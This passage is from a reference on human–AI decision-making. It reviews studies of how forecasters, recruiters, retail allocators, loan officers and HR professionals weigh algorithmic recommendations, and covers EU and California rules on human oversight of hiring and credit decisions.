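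Evidence from radiology supports the first possibility. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight relative to their own information, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). If experienced recruiters behave the same way, reasoning that makes an AI more persuasive might correct a bias instead of creating one. It is practical to test this with professionals. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment on how AI quality affects human effort, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave algorithmic recommendations to a random subset of the recruiters. Adding a fit score from a short interview and varying the displayed reasoning would bring that design closer to the question here.

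### Giving advice the same weight every time

Work on sales forecasting offers an account of why people misuse private information even without any reasoning to persuade them. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, proposed that people combine an algorithm's prediction with their own by taking a weighted average:

final estimate = *w* × AI estimate + (1 − *w*) × own estimate

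Averaging is often reasonable, but people barely change *w* from one case to the next. They give the algorithm about the same weight whether or not they know something important that it lacks. The researchers call this naive advice weighting.

Suppose a planner must forecast sales of an umbrella and a raincoat, and the algorithm predicts 100 units of each. For the umbrella, she has only the sales history, which the algorithm also uses. She reads it a little too pessimistically and forecasts 80. She reads the raincoat's history the same way, but she also knows that a nearby school has just ordered 80 raincoats, so she forecasts 160. The best forecasts would be 100 umbrellas and 180 raincoats.

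| | Umbrella | Raincoat |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's estimate | 100 | 100 |
| Planner's own estimate | 80 | 160 |
| Average with *w* = 0.5 | 90 | 130 |
| Algorithm's estimate plus the school's order | 100 | 180 |

With *w* = 0.5 she forecasts 10 umbrellas too few because she gave weight to her own poor reading of the history, and 50 raincoats too few because she gave half the weight to an algorithm that lacked the decisive fact. No single weight corrects both forecasts. Using only the algorithm's forecasts (*w* = 1) gets umbrellas right but leaves raincoats 80 short, while using only her own (*w* = 0) leaves each 20 short. She does best by starting from the algorithm's number and changing it only for what she alone knows.

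In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products while able to see an algorithm's predictions. Balakrishnan and colleagues found the bias they had expected and estimated that it increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

### The same arithmetic in a hiring decision

People can't average two yes-or-no hiring decisions, but they may do something similar with their estimates of how promising a candidate is. For example, a manager might put a candidate's chance of being a good hire at 60% and take the AI's "reject" to imply a chance of 30%. If she weights the two equally, she gets 45% and rejects the candidate. If a high fit score then raises her own estimate to 90%, the average becomes 60% and she overrides the AI.

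A manager can give the AI's recommendation the same weight as before and still disagree where she previously agreed, because her own estimate has changed. In the second half of the hiring experiment, agreement with the AI fell from 88.7% to 77.3% without reasoning. This drop does not prove that participants adjusted how much they trusted the AI, because their own estimates had changed and a fixed weight could have produced the overrides.

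Suppose that reading the AI's reasoning raises *w* from 0.5 to 0.7. Without the fit score, her average drops to 39%, and she rejects the candidate as before. With the fit score, it is 48%, so she rejects someone she would otherwise have hired. The extra trust changes her decision only when she has private information, by cancelling the effect of that information. This would fit the results, in which reasoning raised agreement by 1 to 2 points in the first half and by about 4 in the second. Chen and colleagues did not estimate anyone's weights, so this is only one possible explanation.

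A participant could also count the same evidence twice. In the second half, the AI had no information that she lacked. It could still help by making better sense of education and experience, but its "reject" was based on ratings she had already considered. Say she scores the evidence from those two ratings at −1 and the evidence from fit at +1.5. Her total is +0.5, which favours hiring. If she then counts the AI's rejection as new evidence worth −1, her total falls to −0.5 and she changes her mind, although she has learned nothing new about the candidate.

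*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this correlation neglect. In its model, the value of advice depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. The radiologists made this error too, even though they gave the AI too little weight overall. Displaying the AI's reasoning might make the error worse, since three paragraphs about education and experience can feel like three more reasons to reject. But the extensive text had no more effect on agreement than the brief one, which counts against the idea that people add up the arguments.

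### Showing which inputs the algorithm uses

People who don't know what an algorithm has taken into account can't tell when their own knowledge adds something. The planner might assume that the system already has the school's order. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore tested what they call feature transparency, which means showing people which inputs the algorithm uses. This reveals much less than explaining a particular prediction, because how the algorithm combines its inputs can stay hidden. Prediction error fell by 25%, and participants became better at judging when and how far to depart from the algorithm.

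In a further experiment, the researchers tried to stop people from averaging altogether by encouraging them to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of private information, as in the last row of the table above. Error fell by 34%. The two reductions come from separate experiments, so the nine-point difference between them does not precisely measure how much the second remedy adds.

Designers can also have a system ask managers only how much to adjust its prediction for their private information. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong compared this approach with asking people for a complete forecast. They proved that asking for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions if people make random errors. The advantage grows with people's errors in using the public data, because the algorithm takes over that task, and shrinks with their errors in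 using private information, because those errors remain in the adjustment. Experiments with students and online workers supported both effects.

For the planner, this means entering "+80 for the school order" instead of "160". A recruiter who sees only "reject" has no number to adjust. A designer could show her a score and ask what she knows that is not in the file, and how much it should change the score. These forecasting experiments do not establish whether this would work for judging people, where the adjustment is harder to express in units.

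### Why disclosure did not solve the hiring problem

The hiring result does not contradict the finding by Balakrishnan and colleagues, because the two experiments varied different things. Balakrishnan and colleagues compared people who could see the algorithm's inputs with people who could not, and disclosure helped. Chen and colleagues told everyone exactly which score the AI lacked and varied the reasoning. Participants who read the AI's reasoning still deferred to it more, so disclosure did not cancel the effect of reading a persuasive text. Because everyone received the disclosure, the experiment can't show that it is useless, and participants might have done considerably worse without it.

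The form of the disclosure may also matter. Participants in the hiring experiment learned about the missing score before the second half, then read up to three paragraphs on each of 20 candidates about the two scores the AI did have. By the tenth candidate, the AI's argument was probably more vivid than the earlier notice. A line beside each recommendation, such as "This recommendation does not take your interview into account", would put the warning next to the argument. This is a guess, but a firm could test it cheaply by randomising both the line and the reasoning, so that some managers see both, some see one and some see neither.

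Until someone runs that test, the safer choice for managers with good private information is to show them what the AI has not seen and leave out its written argument for its conclusion. The forecasting experiments support showing managers what the AI has not seen, but the evidence for leaving out the argument is weaker because it depends on a difference of perhaps one to three mistakes per hundred candidates in a simplified task.

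## Stocking shops with a simple rule or an opaque model

Tapestry, the New York fashion company behind Coach and Kate Spade, employs product allocators who decide how many of each item to send to each shop. Sending a shop too few handbags loses sales, and sending too many leaves it with stock that another shop could have sold. An algorithm can propose a quantity, which the allocator accepts or changes.

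*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at Tapestry in which allocators performed better with a model they could not interpret than with one they could, and accepted more of its recommendations. The forecasting experiments in the previous section suggest the opposite, that allocators should do better when they know what an algorithm takes into account.

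### Two ways to predict sales

The readable model was a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For example, if the weights were 50% for the latest week, 30% for the week before and 20% for the earliest, a shop that sold 10, 6 and 4 bags in those weeks would get a forecast of 5 + 1.8 + 0.8, or 7.6 bags. An allocator can redo this sum and see which week contributed most to the forecast.

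The opaque model used machine learning to find patterns in 16 weeks of data, along with information such as promotions and holidays. According to Brown in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* (MIT Sloan School of Management), allocators made half of their decisions with each model. Some of each model's recommendations conflicted with the allocators' first judgment.

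The difference in acceptance appeared when allocators felt very uncertain about demand. When they overruled the readable model, shops ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and took in less revenue. Brown gives the direction of these effects but no acceptance rates or sales figures, so it is unclear whether the losses were large enough to matter to a company of Tapestry's size.

She also doesn't say what the researchers randomised, which affects how far to trust the comparison. If they assigned whole products to one model or the other, a few unpredictable handbags could distort the result, as could a few unusually stubborn allocators if they assigned people. Assigning shops would create a different problem, because a bag sent to one shop is no longer available to another. DeStefano and colleagues write only that the opaque model "was associated with" higher acceptance and performance.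 Georgetown University's profile of Tim DeStefano still lists only the 2022 working paper, so the study may not have gone through journal review.

### Why allocators corrected the rule they understood

To explain the result, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision makers, two managers and two of the algorithm's developers. They concluded that allocators overestimated how well they understood the causes of sales and engaged in "overconfident troubleshooting". When the readable model proposed a surprising number, allocators worked out a story about how the inputs had produced it, then corrected what they took to be the mistake.

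In the example above, an allocator might remember that one customer bought four bags last week for a wedding party, decide the forecast of 7.6 is too high, and send five. Her story may be true, but the average already discounts last week by half, and other customers may come in for reasons she can't foresee.

An allocator who follows every step of the calculation can still misread the sales figures. If a shop had only two bags last week and sold both, its records show sales of two, although ten customers may have wanted one. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines this error in grocery stores. According to its abstract, after a product had sold out, decision makers ordered less than an automated system proposed and got worse results. The researchers attribute this to "censorship bias", a failure to allow for the demand that sales records miss.

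The allocators had no such way to challenge the machine-learning model, but they knew that respected colleagues with experience like their own had helped to develop and test it. DeStefano and colleagues think the allocators accepted the model partly because they couldn't pick it apart and partly because of "social proofing", in which people who are unsure what to do often follow others who seem to know more.

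This account is plausible, but the researchers developed it after seeing a puzzling result, and they didn't test either part of it separately. Ten decision makers can describe how they reason about a recommendation, but they may not know which of their reasons changed their decisions.

Overconfident troubleshooting would at least explain why reasons had opposite effects at Tapestry and at Solve. At Solve, GPT-4's narratives gave reasons for its conclusion, and screeners agreed with it more often. At Tapestry, the weighted average came with only the numbers and the method, which an allocator could use to argue against the recommendation as easily as for it.

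### Whether readability caused the difference

Besides differing in readability, the two models used different data, and the allocators knew that colleagues had worked on the opaque one. Any of these differences could have affected acceptance.

The simplest objection is that allocators followed the opaque model because it was better. DeStefano and colleagues describe the models as having "a similar level of performance", but similar average performance doesn't rule this out, because two models can be equally accurate on average and go wrong in different weeks. The simple model's three-week average will usually be too low just before Christmas. Allocators know this, and the machine-learning model already accounts for it, so they have good reason to override the simple model more often, even if they aren't overconfident.

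The sales results count against this more generous reading. Shops did worse with the simple model, but they should have done at least as well with it if the two models were equally good to begin with and allocators had mostly been adding knowledge that the simple one lacked.

That argument holds only if the models were equally good on the decisions being compared. Brown describes the finding more narrowly than the paper's abstract does, saying that overruling led to worse results "in situations where" the two models performed similarly. If the models were equal only in some situations, better recommendations may explain part of the overall advantage.

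Suppose customers will want to buy 20 bags from a shop in a holiday week. The simple model recommends stocking 8, and the allocator raises this to 15. The opaque machine-learning model recommends 18, and the allocator accepts it. The shop sells three more bags with the opaque model, but overriding the simple model still helped, because it added seven sales. To find out whether overrides did harm, the researchers would have to compare each one with what would have happened if the allocator had accepted the recommendation.

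Tapestry could separate these explanations by giving everyone recommendations from the same model. A random half of the allocators would see how the model works, and a random half of each group would learn that colleagues had tested it. Comparing the four groups would then show the effects of readability and endorsement, with data and accuracy held constant.

We Count, a project of the Inclusive Design Research Centre, summarises a series of experiments that tested more directly how people respond to additional information about a model. The information had negligible or harmful effects. Greater transparency made people worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. These participants corrected the model too little, whereas Tapestry's allocators seem to have corrected theirs too much. Together, the findings give reason to doubt that a readable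 model helps people know when to override it, but they do not establish that readability always lowers acceptance.

Research on retail pricing has led to advice that seems to contradict the Tapestry result. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied managers who were slow to give up an old way of setting prices when a new analytical tool arrived. Drawing on this research, IESE Business School advises that such tools should explain the logic of their recommendations, especially when a recommendation departs from an accepted rule of thumb. It also suggests comparing results with those of earlier seasons, so that managers can see whether the new method works.

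The second suggestion fits Tapestry well. People the allocators respected reassured them that the model worked, but the allocators did not learn how it worked. A track record would be a better basis for similar reassurance, since colleagues can be wrong about a model they helped to build.

### When an unexpected suggestion is wrong

Accepting the opaque model appears to have helped Tapestry, but the same willingness to accept a worse model could do harm. *Sensemaking and AI* (di Prisco and Dello Russo, 2026) reports three experiments on how people react when an AI makes a suggestion they did not expect and cannot explain. The researchers were interested in what they call frames, the "if this, then that" expectations people use to interpret a situation.

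In the first experiment, participants who found that their own frame had unexpectedly failed during a cognitive task became more likely to accept the AI's suggestion blindly. They also became more likely to put effort into explaining the suggestion.

The second experiment suggests why the effort may not protect them. The researchers analysed what participants said while thinking aloud and found that some had stopped working on the original problem. These participants searched for reasons why the AI could be right and overlooked other available evidence. Di Prisco and Dello Russo call this "problematization pivoting". Their third experiment adds evidence that it can harm performance when the AI's suggestion is wrong.

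An allocator might be certain that sandals sell well in May and then discover that this year they haven't. If an opaque model now proposes sending 30 pairs to Seattle, she may try hard to work out why Seattle needs them, and forget that the shop there is about to close for repairs. Asking her to think carefully about the recommendation might not help, because she is already thinking carefully about why the model might be right instead of checking its proposal against what she knows about the shop.

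This laboratory finding is relevant to Tapestry, where the opaque model had its advantage when allocators felt most uncertain. Feeling uncertain is different from having a firm expectation fail, and a laboratory task is quite different from stocking shops. But if people are most willing to accept an opaque model when their own expectations have proved wrong, high acceptance is weak evidence that the model is right. A firm that uses such a model needs to test it before allocators see its recommendations and keep testing it afterwards.

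### Taking advice in front of an evaluator

The allocators' colleagues seem to have made AI advice easier to accept. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) found in a field experiment that an evaluator can have the opposite effect. He hired 450 US workers on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, to sort images into categories. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer.

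The job paid $10. Workers knew that 30% of them would be offered $20 to repeat it, based on ratings from a human resources specialist. Almog told one randomly chosen group that the specialist would see only their final accuracy, and another that she would also see how often they changed their answers after seeing the AI's recommendation. Everyone knew that she was to rate them on their likely accuracy in another session of the same task, with the same kind of AI help. Using the AI well should therefore have counted in their favour.

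| | AI use private | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Both differences are significant at the 1% level. Workers whose AI use was visible used less of the AI's help. They spent about 10% longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers did not get better at choosing when to switch.

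Almog then investigated what the workers were afraid of. After the task, workers chose whether the public feedback on their Upwork profile should emphasise their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. Some learned that the feedback would also state whether their use of AI was above or below average. These workers were more than twice as likely as the others to choose confidence. Workers apparently worried that relying on AI would make them look unsure of themselves.

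A third group learned that the specialist had been told they were carefully selected and had a good record on the platform, but this reassurance did not stop them from holding back from using the AI. Their fear had some basis. When Almog rehired workers to rate one another and tied each rater's pay to a partner's future accuracy, the raters penalised three additional switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer.

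Prejudice against AI users may not explain all of that penalty. A worker can switch to the AI's answer only if her first answer was different, so frequent switching may suggest that her first answers were poor. An evaluator might reasonably consider this, although the job was to be accurate with AI help and the profile already showed final accuracy.

Managers who worry that staff are approving recommendations without reading them may start monitoring override rates. As the first part of this reference showed, these rates are a poor guide to how many decisions are correct. Almog's result suggests that monitoring them can also make decisions worse, because people may override sound advice to look independent. A company can keep override records to test the system but leave them out of performance reviews.

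Almog expects the effect to be larger in ordinary workplaces, where the criteria for a good evaluation are less clear. But he notes that heavy use of AI could, in principle, signal adaptability and technical skill. In a firm that rewards using AI, people might accept too much of its advice when their choices are visible. If the AI were wrong more often, a little reluctance to follow it could raise accuracy.

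### The price of a rule that fits in one sentence

Some firms want a readable model for reasons other than staff acceptance. For example, a shop assistant may have to explain to a customer why someone else got a discount and she didn't. Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, estimated how much a retailer would lose by using a rule that the assistant could state in a sentence.

Zhang required such a rule to be easy to follow, short enough for conversation, and the entire policy, with no hidden model behind it. One of his examples meets all three conditions. It is a single sentence offering a promotion to customers who live in Chicago and have bought nothing for thirty days. The sentence is also a faithful explanation in the sense used earlier, since it determines who gets the promotion.

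The data came from an experiment with 176,961 households, in which a durable goods retailer mailed a $10 discount to some of them at random. The outcome was each household's spending in December 2003. Because the mailing was random, researchers can estimate the profit from a mailing rule that the retailer never used. They take the average profit from households that the rule would select and that happened to get the discount, and the average from those that it would not select and that happened not to get it. Weighting these averages by the sizes of the selected and unselected groups gives the expected profit per customer.

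Zhang searched for the most profitable one-sentence rule, with three conditions, for deciding which customers get a discount, and compared it with the best of several black-box methods, one that used a deep neural network. The rule earned 23 cents (7.5%) less per customer than that method and 38 cents (16%) more than sending everyone the discount.

The 7.5% figure is a share of total profit, most of which the retailer would have earned without any targeting. The black-box method added 61 cents per customer over mailing everyone, and the one-sentence rule added 38 cents, so choosing the rule gave up about 38% of the benefit of targeting. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much the retailer values being able to explain its targeting.

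In return, the firm gets a policy that its staff can justify, customers can understand and regulators can inspect. Managers can also spot a strange condition before it does damage. Zhang doesn't put a price on these benefits, but he compares the cost with a possible fine under European data protection law. At 23 cents per customer, the cost for a firm with ten million customers is $2.3 million a month. A $20 million fine with a 10% chance of enforcement has a lower expected cost, $2 million, so a firm that cared only about money might choose to break the law.

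This comparison is illustrative, because the 10% is an assumption and a December promotion may not represent other months. Scholars also disagree about whether the law requires a readable policy. If a list of the factors behind each decision is enough, a firm could keep its black-box model and avoid most of the cost.

The winning sentence is less conversational than the Chicago example. It selects people who were in the top half of Christmas spenders over the last two years but not in the top half of spring spenders, or who were in the bottom half during last year's holiday promotion. An assistant could read this out, but a customer might ask why spending in spring should disqualify her from a discount. The rule describes the decision completely but doesn't give a reason she would find fair. Customers who know a rule can also exploit it, such as by delaying a purchase until thirty days have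 passed. The 2003 data can't capture this because nobody had announced a rule.

Zhang also shows that firms should search directly for the best readable rule. Training a black-box model first and then approximating it with a readable rule yields less profit, because the rule that best imitates the model may not earn the most.

Tapestry's weighted average was probably not the best readable rule either. A version that also raised the forecast by a fixed percentage in holiday weeks would still be easy to check, and it would remove one of the allocators' best reasons for overriding it. Testing that version against the machine-learning model would give a fairer estimate of how much performance is lost by using a readable rule to stock shops. Zhang's 7.5% can't replace that estimate because nobody adjusts his rule's output, while at Tapestry the final quantity also depends on how allocators respond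 to the number they see.

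## Checking AI recommendations on loans and hires for discrimination

A regulator can read Zhang's one-sentence discount rule and see whom it leaves out. Most models that rank job applicants or predict loan defaults are too complex to check this way, so lawmakers rely on a human reviewer, who is supposed to notice a discriminatory recommendation and override it.

### What the law requires of a reviewer

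The EU's AI Act classifies systems for recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to build these systems so that a person can oversee them effectively and protect people's fundamental rights. The reviewer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and disregard it, while staying aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 requires the employer or lender to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Article 86 lets someone who receives a seriously adverse decision ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

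An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for recruitment and credit-scoring systems now start on 2 December 2027. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing.

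The reviewer has no simple test for discrimination. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, someone who oversees hiring recommendations has to consider EU non-discrimination law and is not bound by the statistical measure of fairness that the system's provider chose. That law has depended more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics. If the reviewer agrees with the AI, it is therefore hard to tell whether it influenced her unduly or was right.

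California's legislature sent SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, to the governor in September 2026. The bill would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline workers, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). If the system was the primary evaluator, a person would have to review and corroborate the decision, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026). Workers could also ask to see the data behind the decision. Bills signed that month take effect on 1 January 2027 unless they set another date, according to California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026).

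SB 947 covers firing and discipline, but not hiring. In 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill that also covered hiring and promotion. He objected that it imposed notice requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", according to HR Dive. Separately, American lenders that refuse credit with the help of AI must give borrowers "specific" and "accurate" reasons. The federal consumer finance regulator restated this duty in 2023, according to Infobae.

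In *Better together*, Corrêa (2025) separates the claim that human oversight reduces bias from the claim that it makes a particular person accountable. An employer could make someone accountable by naming a reviewer who never corrects anything. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes, and that organisations should not use one to deflect responsibility for the system's decisions. Experiments can test whether reviewers reduce bias.

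### Choosing not to see the reasons

Reviewers can't act on evidence of discrimination if they don't look at it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) tested whether people choose to look. Participants recruited online acted as loan officers for a private US lender, which used randomly selected responses to decide on real, interest-free loans of $10,000. Each participant considered two unemployed borrowers, one whom an AI had classed as low-risk and one whom it had classed as high-risk. Participants could follow the AI and approve one loan, or override it and approve both.

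*Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, the plan Chan (2025) registered for a study of 2,500 participants, included several versions of the explanation. One described only vaguely how the neural network worked. Another added a SHAP list of the financial factors behind the high-risk label, and a third also showed how much race and gender contributed.

About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Chan paid participants either a fixed bonus of $0.50 or $1 if the loan was repaid. Those offered the repayment bonus were more likely to look at the prediction but 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%, more likely to decline the explanation, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper. That works out to about 45% declining with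 the fixed bonus and 54% with the repayment bonus. If the groups were equal in size, about 50% would have declined overall, but the share in *Explanations on Mute* is about 55%, so the two summaries probably cover different sets of participants.

Any tendency to skip explanations to save effort should be similar in two randomly formed groups, so it doesn't account for the difference between them. When Chan replaced race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even, the difference between the bonus groups almost vanished. It also shrank when he framed the explanation as purely financial. Participants with money at stake therefore seem to have avoided learning about discrimination in particular. This let them follow the profitable recommendation without knowing that race or gender had affected it.

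Participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally when the explanation showed that the AI had penalised one for being female or non-White. Altiorem reports this as a 40.6% relative increase, which means the share rose from about 18% to about 26%. Roughly three quarters apparently still followed the AI after learning that race or gender had counted against the borrower. Chan's plan included groups that always saw the explanation and groups that never did, so he could estimate this effect without comparing people who wanted to look with people who didn't.

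Participants also disapproved of others who chose not to learn whether race and gender mattered. They could pay a small amount to reduce another person's bonus, and the penalties were 51% higher for people who had avoided this information.

The participants took part online and had at most a dollar at stake. A professional loan officer may earn much more from loans that perform well, but she may also have to answer to an auditor, so the effect would probably differ in size at a bank. Its direction still matters for design, because people whose pay gives them a motive not to press a "show reasons" button will use it least. A lender could display the reasons by default, or have someone without a repayment bonus check them.

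### Failing to see what an explanation is worth

Chan's second experiment removed the conflict between profit and fairness. Participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid, and could buy an explanation of the AI's "high risk" label. The borrower had a two-year gap in employment, and the explanation would show whether this gap had caused the label.

Participants first stated how much they would pay. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. As in the hiring task with the missing fit score, they now had information that the AI lacked. This made the explanation more useful, because it could show whether the gap was behind the "high risk" label. If it was, participants had good reason to doubt the label. Otherwise, the certificate had little bearing on whether the label was right.

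Yet the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through the reasoning. People may have felt that the new fact answered their question, even though they didn't know whether it was relevant to the AI's assessment.

This complicates the hiring experiment's advice to leave out the AI's written argument when managers have good private information. Chan's explanation didn't argue for a particular label but identified the input behind it, which the participant could check against what she knew. A manager may need that kind of explanation most when she has information the AI lacks, but designers can't rely on her to ask for it.

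### Professionals with fair and discriminatory AI

Reviewers can't avoid an explanation that is always on the screen. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, used such a display in an experiment with professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first needed applicants whose real performance they knew, so they had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for doing a job. The same people received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to return to the lender.

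The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would perform well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent, so they are called discriminatory here.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 of the professionals decided without AI, 474 saw recommendations from a fair model and 477 saw recommendations from a discriminatory one. They earned more if an applicant they had chosen did more sums or repaid more money.

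The discrimination was easy to see. The screen showed a grade based on the LIME method for every characteristic, so a man might have two pluses beside "Male" and a woman two minuses beside "Female". The researchers also told participants with the discriminatory model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those with the fair model that theirs would not.

Participants followed both kinds of AI equally often, although the researchers had predicted they would follow the fair one more often. They did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

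Without AI, participants favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the bias against men disappeared, but the nationality bias did not. With the discriminatory AI, participants discriminated against women and Italians. Their 55% rate of agreement with the AI was close to chance, but rejecting many of its recommendations did not remove the bias. The discriminatory AI's grades consistently favoured the same groups, so even a weak influence could change the overall pattern.

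*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the experiment, separates the effects of the individual grades. The nationality grades clearly moved choices towards Germans, while the gender grades had only a marginal influence.

Participants had stated their preferences before they began. Those who preferred men, for example, chose more men. The researchers say that participants overrode the fair AI partly to suit such preferences. But these preferences affected choices about equally in all three groups, including the one without AI, so the fair AI did not reduce the effect of people's own biases, and neither AI increased it.

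### What the overrides cost

The full report also compares the applicants that participants chose with those that the AI recommended.

| | Banking: units repaid | Hiring: sums completed |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Chosen with fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Recommended by fair AI | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Chosen with discriminatory AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Recommended by discriminatory AI | 119.8 | 64.8 |

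With or without AI, participants did no better than if they had chosen at random. Those with AI would have earned more by following every recommendation. That gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers trained and tested the models on the same 528 people, and an AI usually does better on people it has already learned from.

The table also shows that if employers had always followed the AI, switching from the discriminatory model to the fair one would have lost them 3.6 sums per hire. In practice, they hired equally productive applicants with either model, because they overrode both so often. An employer gains nothing from better predictions if its staff don't act on them, which weakens the usual argument that keeping gender in a model improves prediction.

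The model was "fair" only in the sense that it did not use gender or nationality as inputs. The researchers dropped both after standard methods for reducing the two biases together gave unsatisfactory results. Income can still carry information about gender if men earn more. The model also used age, although EU law prohibits age discrimination in employment as well. A reviewer who trusted the "fair" label would have had no reason to look for either problem.

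Everyone who had an AI also saw the grades, so the experiment can't establish whether the explanations helped or harmed. Participants might have discriminated more without them. The experiment shows that visible evidence of discrimination, together with a warning, was not enough to prevent it. Much like Chan's repayment bonus, paying participants only for performance gave them a reason to accept a biased grade if they thought it predicted well. Twelve pairs are too few to show how attention changes over a long day of reviewing.

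Follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers suggest another reason. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions turned out well. These volunteers may not represent the whole sample, but a reviewer without instructions could reasonably assume that she is meant to use any grade her employer displays. An employer that considers gender irrelevant should remove the grade and its effect on the total score, so that the reviewer doesn't have to subtract it herself.

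### Overriding because gender appears in the explanation

Some reviewers do react when they see gender in an explanation. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision Making* (2024), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl studied an AI that predicted from short biographies whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants read the same biographies and decided whether to override the AI. Some explanations highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research" or "schools", and others highlighted gendered words such as "he" or "she".

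Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that people overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted gender. These people suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate than those prompted by job-related words. De-Arteaga concludes that the explanations did not lead to better or fairer decisions.

A highlighted "she" suggests that gender affected the AI's prediction, but the prediction may still be right. When an AI is usually right, overriding it at random lowers accuracy, even if the reviewer is right to suspect bias. To do better, the reviewer needs to know which way gender pushed the prediction and whether the prediction would have been different without it. If the AI tends to underrate women, the reviewer should doubt a prediction of "teacher" for a woman much more than a prediction of "professor".

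People can have reasons besides accuracy to override an AI recommendation. If an employer rejects a woman partly because of her gender, the decision may be unlawful even if a fair process would also have rejected her. Chan's participants seem to have had a reason like this, because their overrides did not depend on how accurate they believed the AI was. But guessing a stranger's occupation from a biography does not wrong anyone in this way, so an override in this experiment could help only by being correct or by making errors more equal between men and women.

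### The parole study that found fairer decisions

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. Their explanation was a chart, which gave people more information than a highlighted word does. It showed how biased the AI was overall, in which direction, and how much each input contributed.

Such a chart depends on which of several definitions of fairness it uses. Demographic parity requires the same rate of favourable decisions for each group. Equality of opportunity requires the same rate only among people who qualify. The chart instead compared the share of the AI's predictions of reoffending that were correct in each group. If the AI was right about 70% of the white candidates it predicted would reoffend and 50% of the Black candidates, the chart would show a gap of 20 percentage points.

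In one experiment, 48 Americans, half of them Black and half white, decided whether to grant parole. Each made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation and 32 with a recommendation and a chart, in varying order. The researchers attached each of a set of real criminal histories to Black and white men and women, so race and sex did not predict who would reoffend. Any difference in how participants treated the groups therefore came from the participants, the recommendations or chance.

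For each participant, the researchers calculated the gap between accuracy on Black and on white candidates. The average gap was 26.6 points without AI, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with charts. The gap between male and female candidates shrank similarly. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout.

But the gap would have shrunk even if neither the AI nor the chart had any effect. An unbiased participant who is right 60% of the time and judges four Black and four white candidates may easily get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points. With 16 candidates in each group, a difference of one correct answer is a gap of only about 6 points. Because the researchers ignored the direction of each gap, these chance differences added up instead of cancelling out.

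| Decisions per participant | Average race gap reported | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8, no AI | 26.6 points | about 27 |
| 16, recommendation | 16.7 points | about 19 |
| 32, recommendation and chart | 11.1 points | about 14 |

The last column assumes that participants were right 60% of the time in both groups and that each decision was independent of the others. Chance alone produces gaps at least as large as those reported, so the figures are no evidence that participants were biased to begin with, or that charts made them fairer. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and found that the different numbers of questions added no significant variability, but this is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic.

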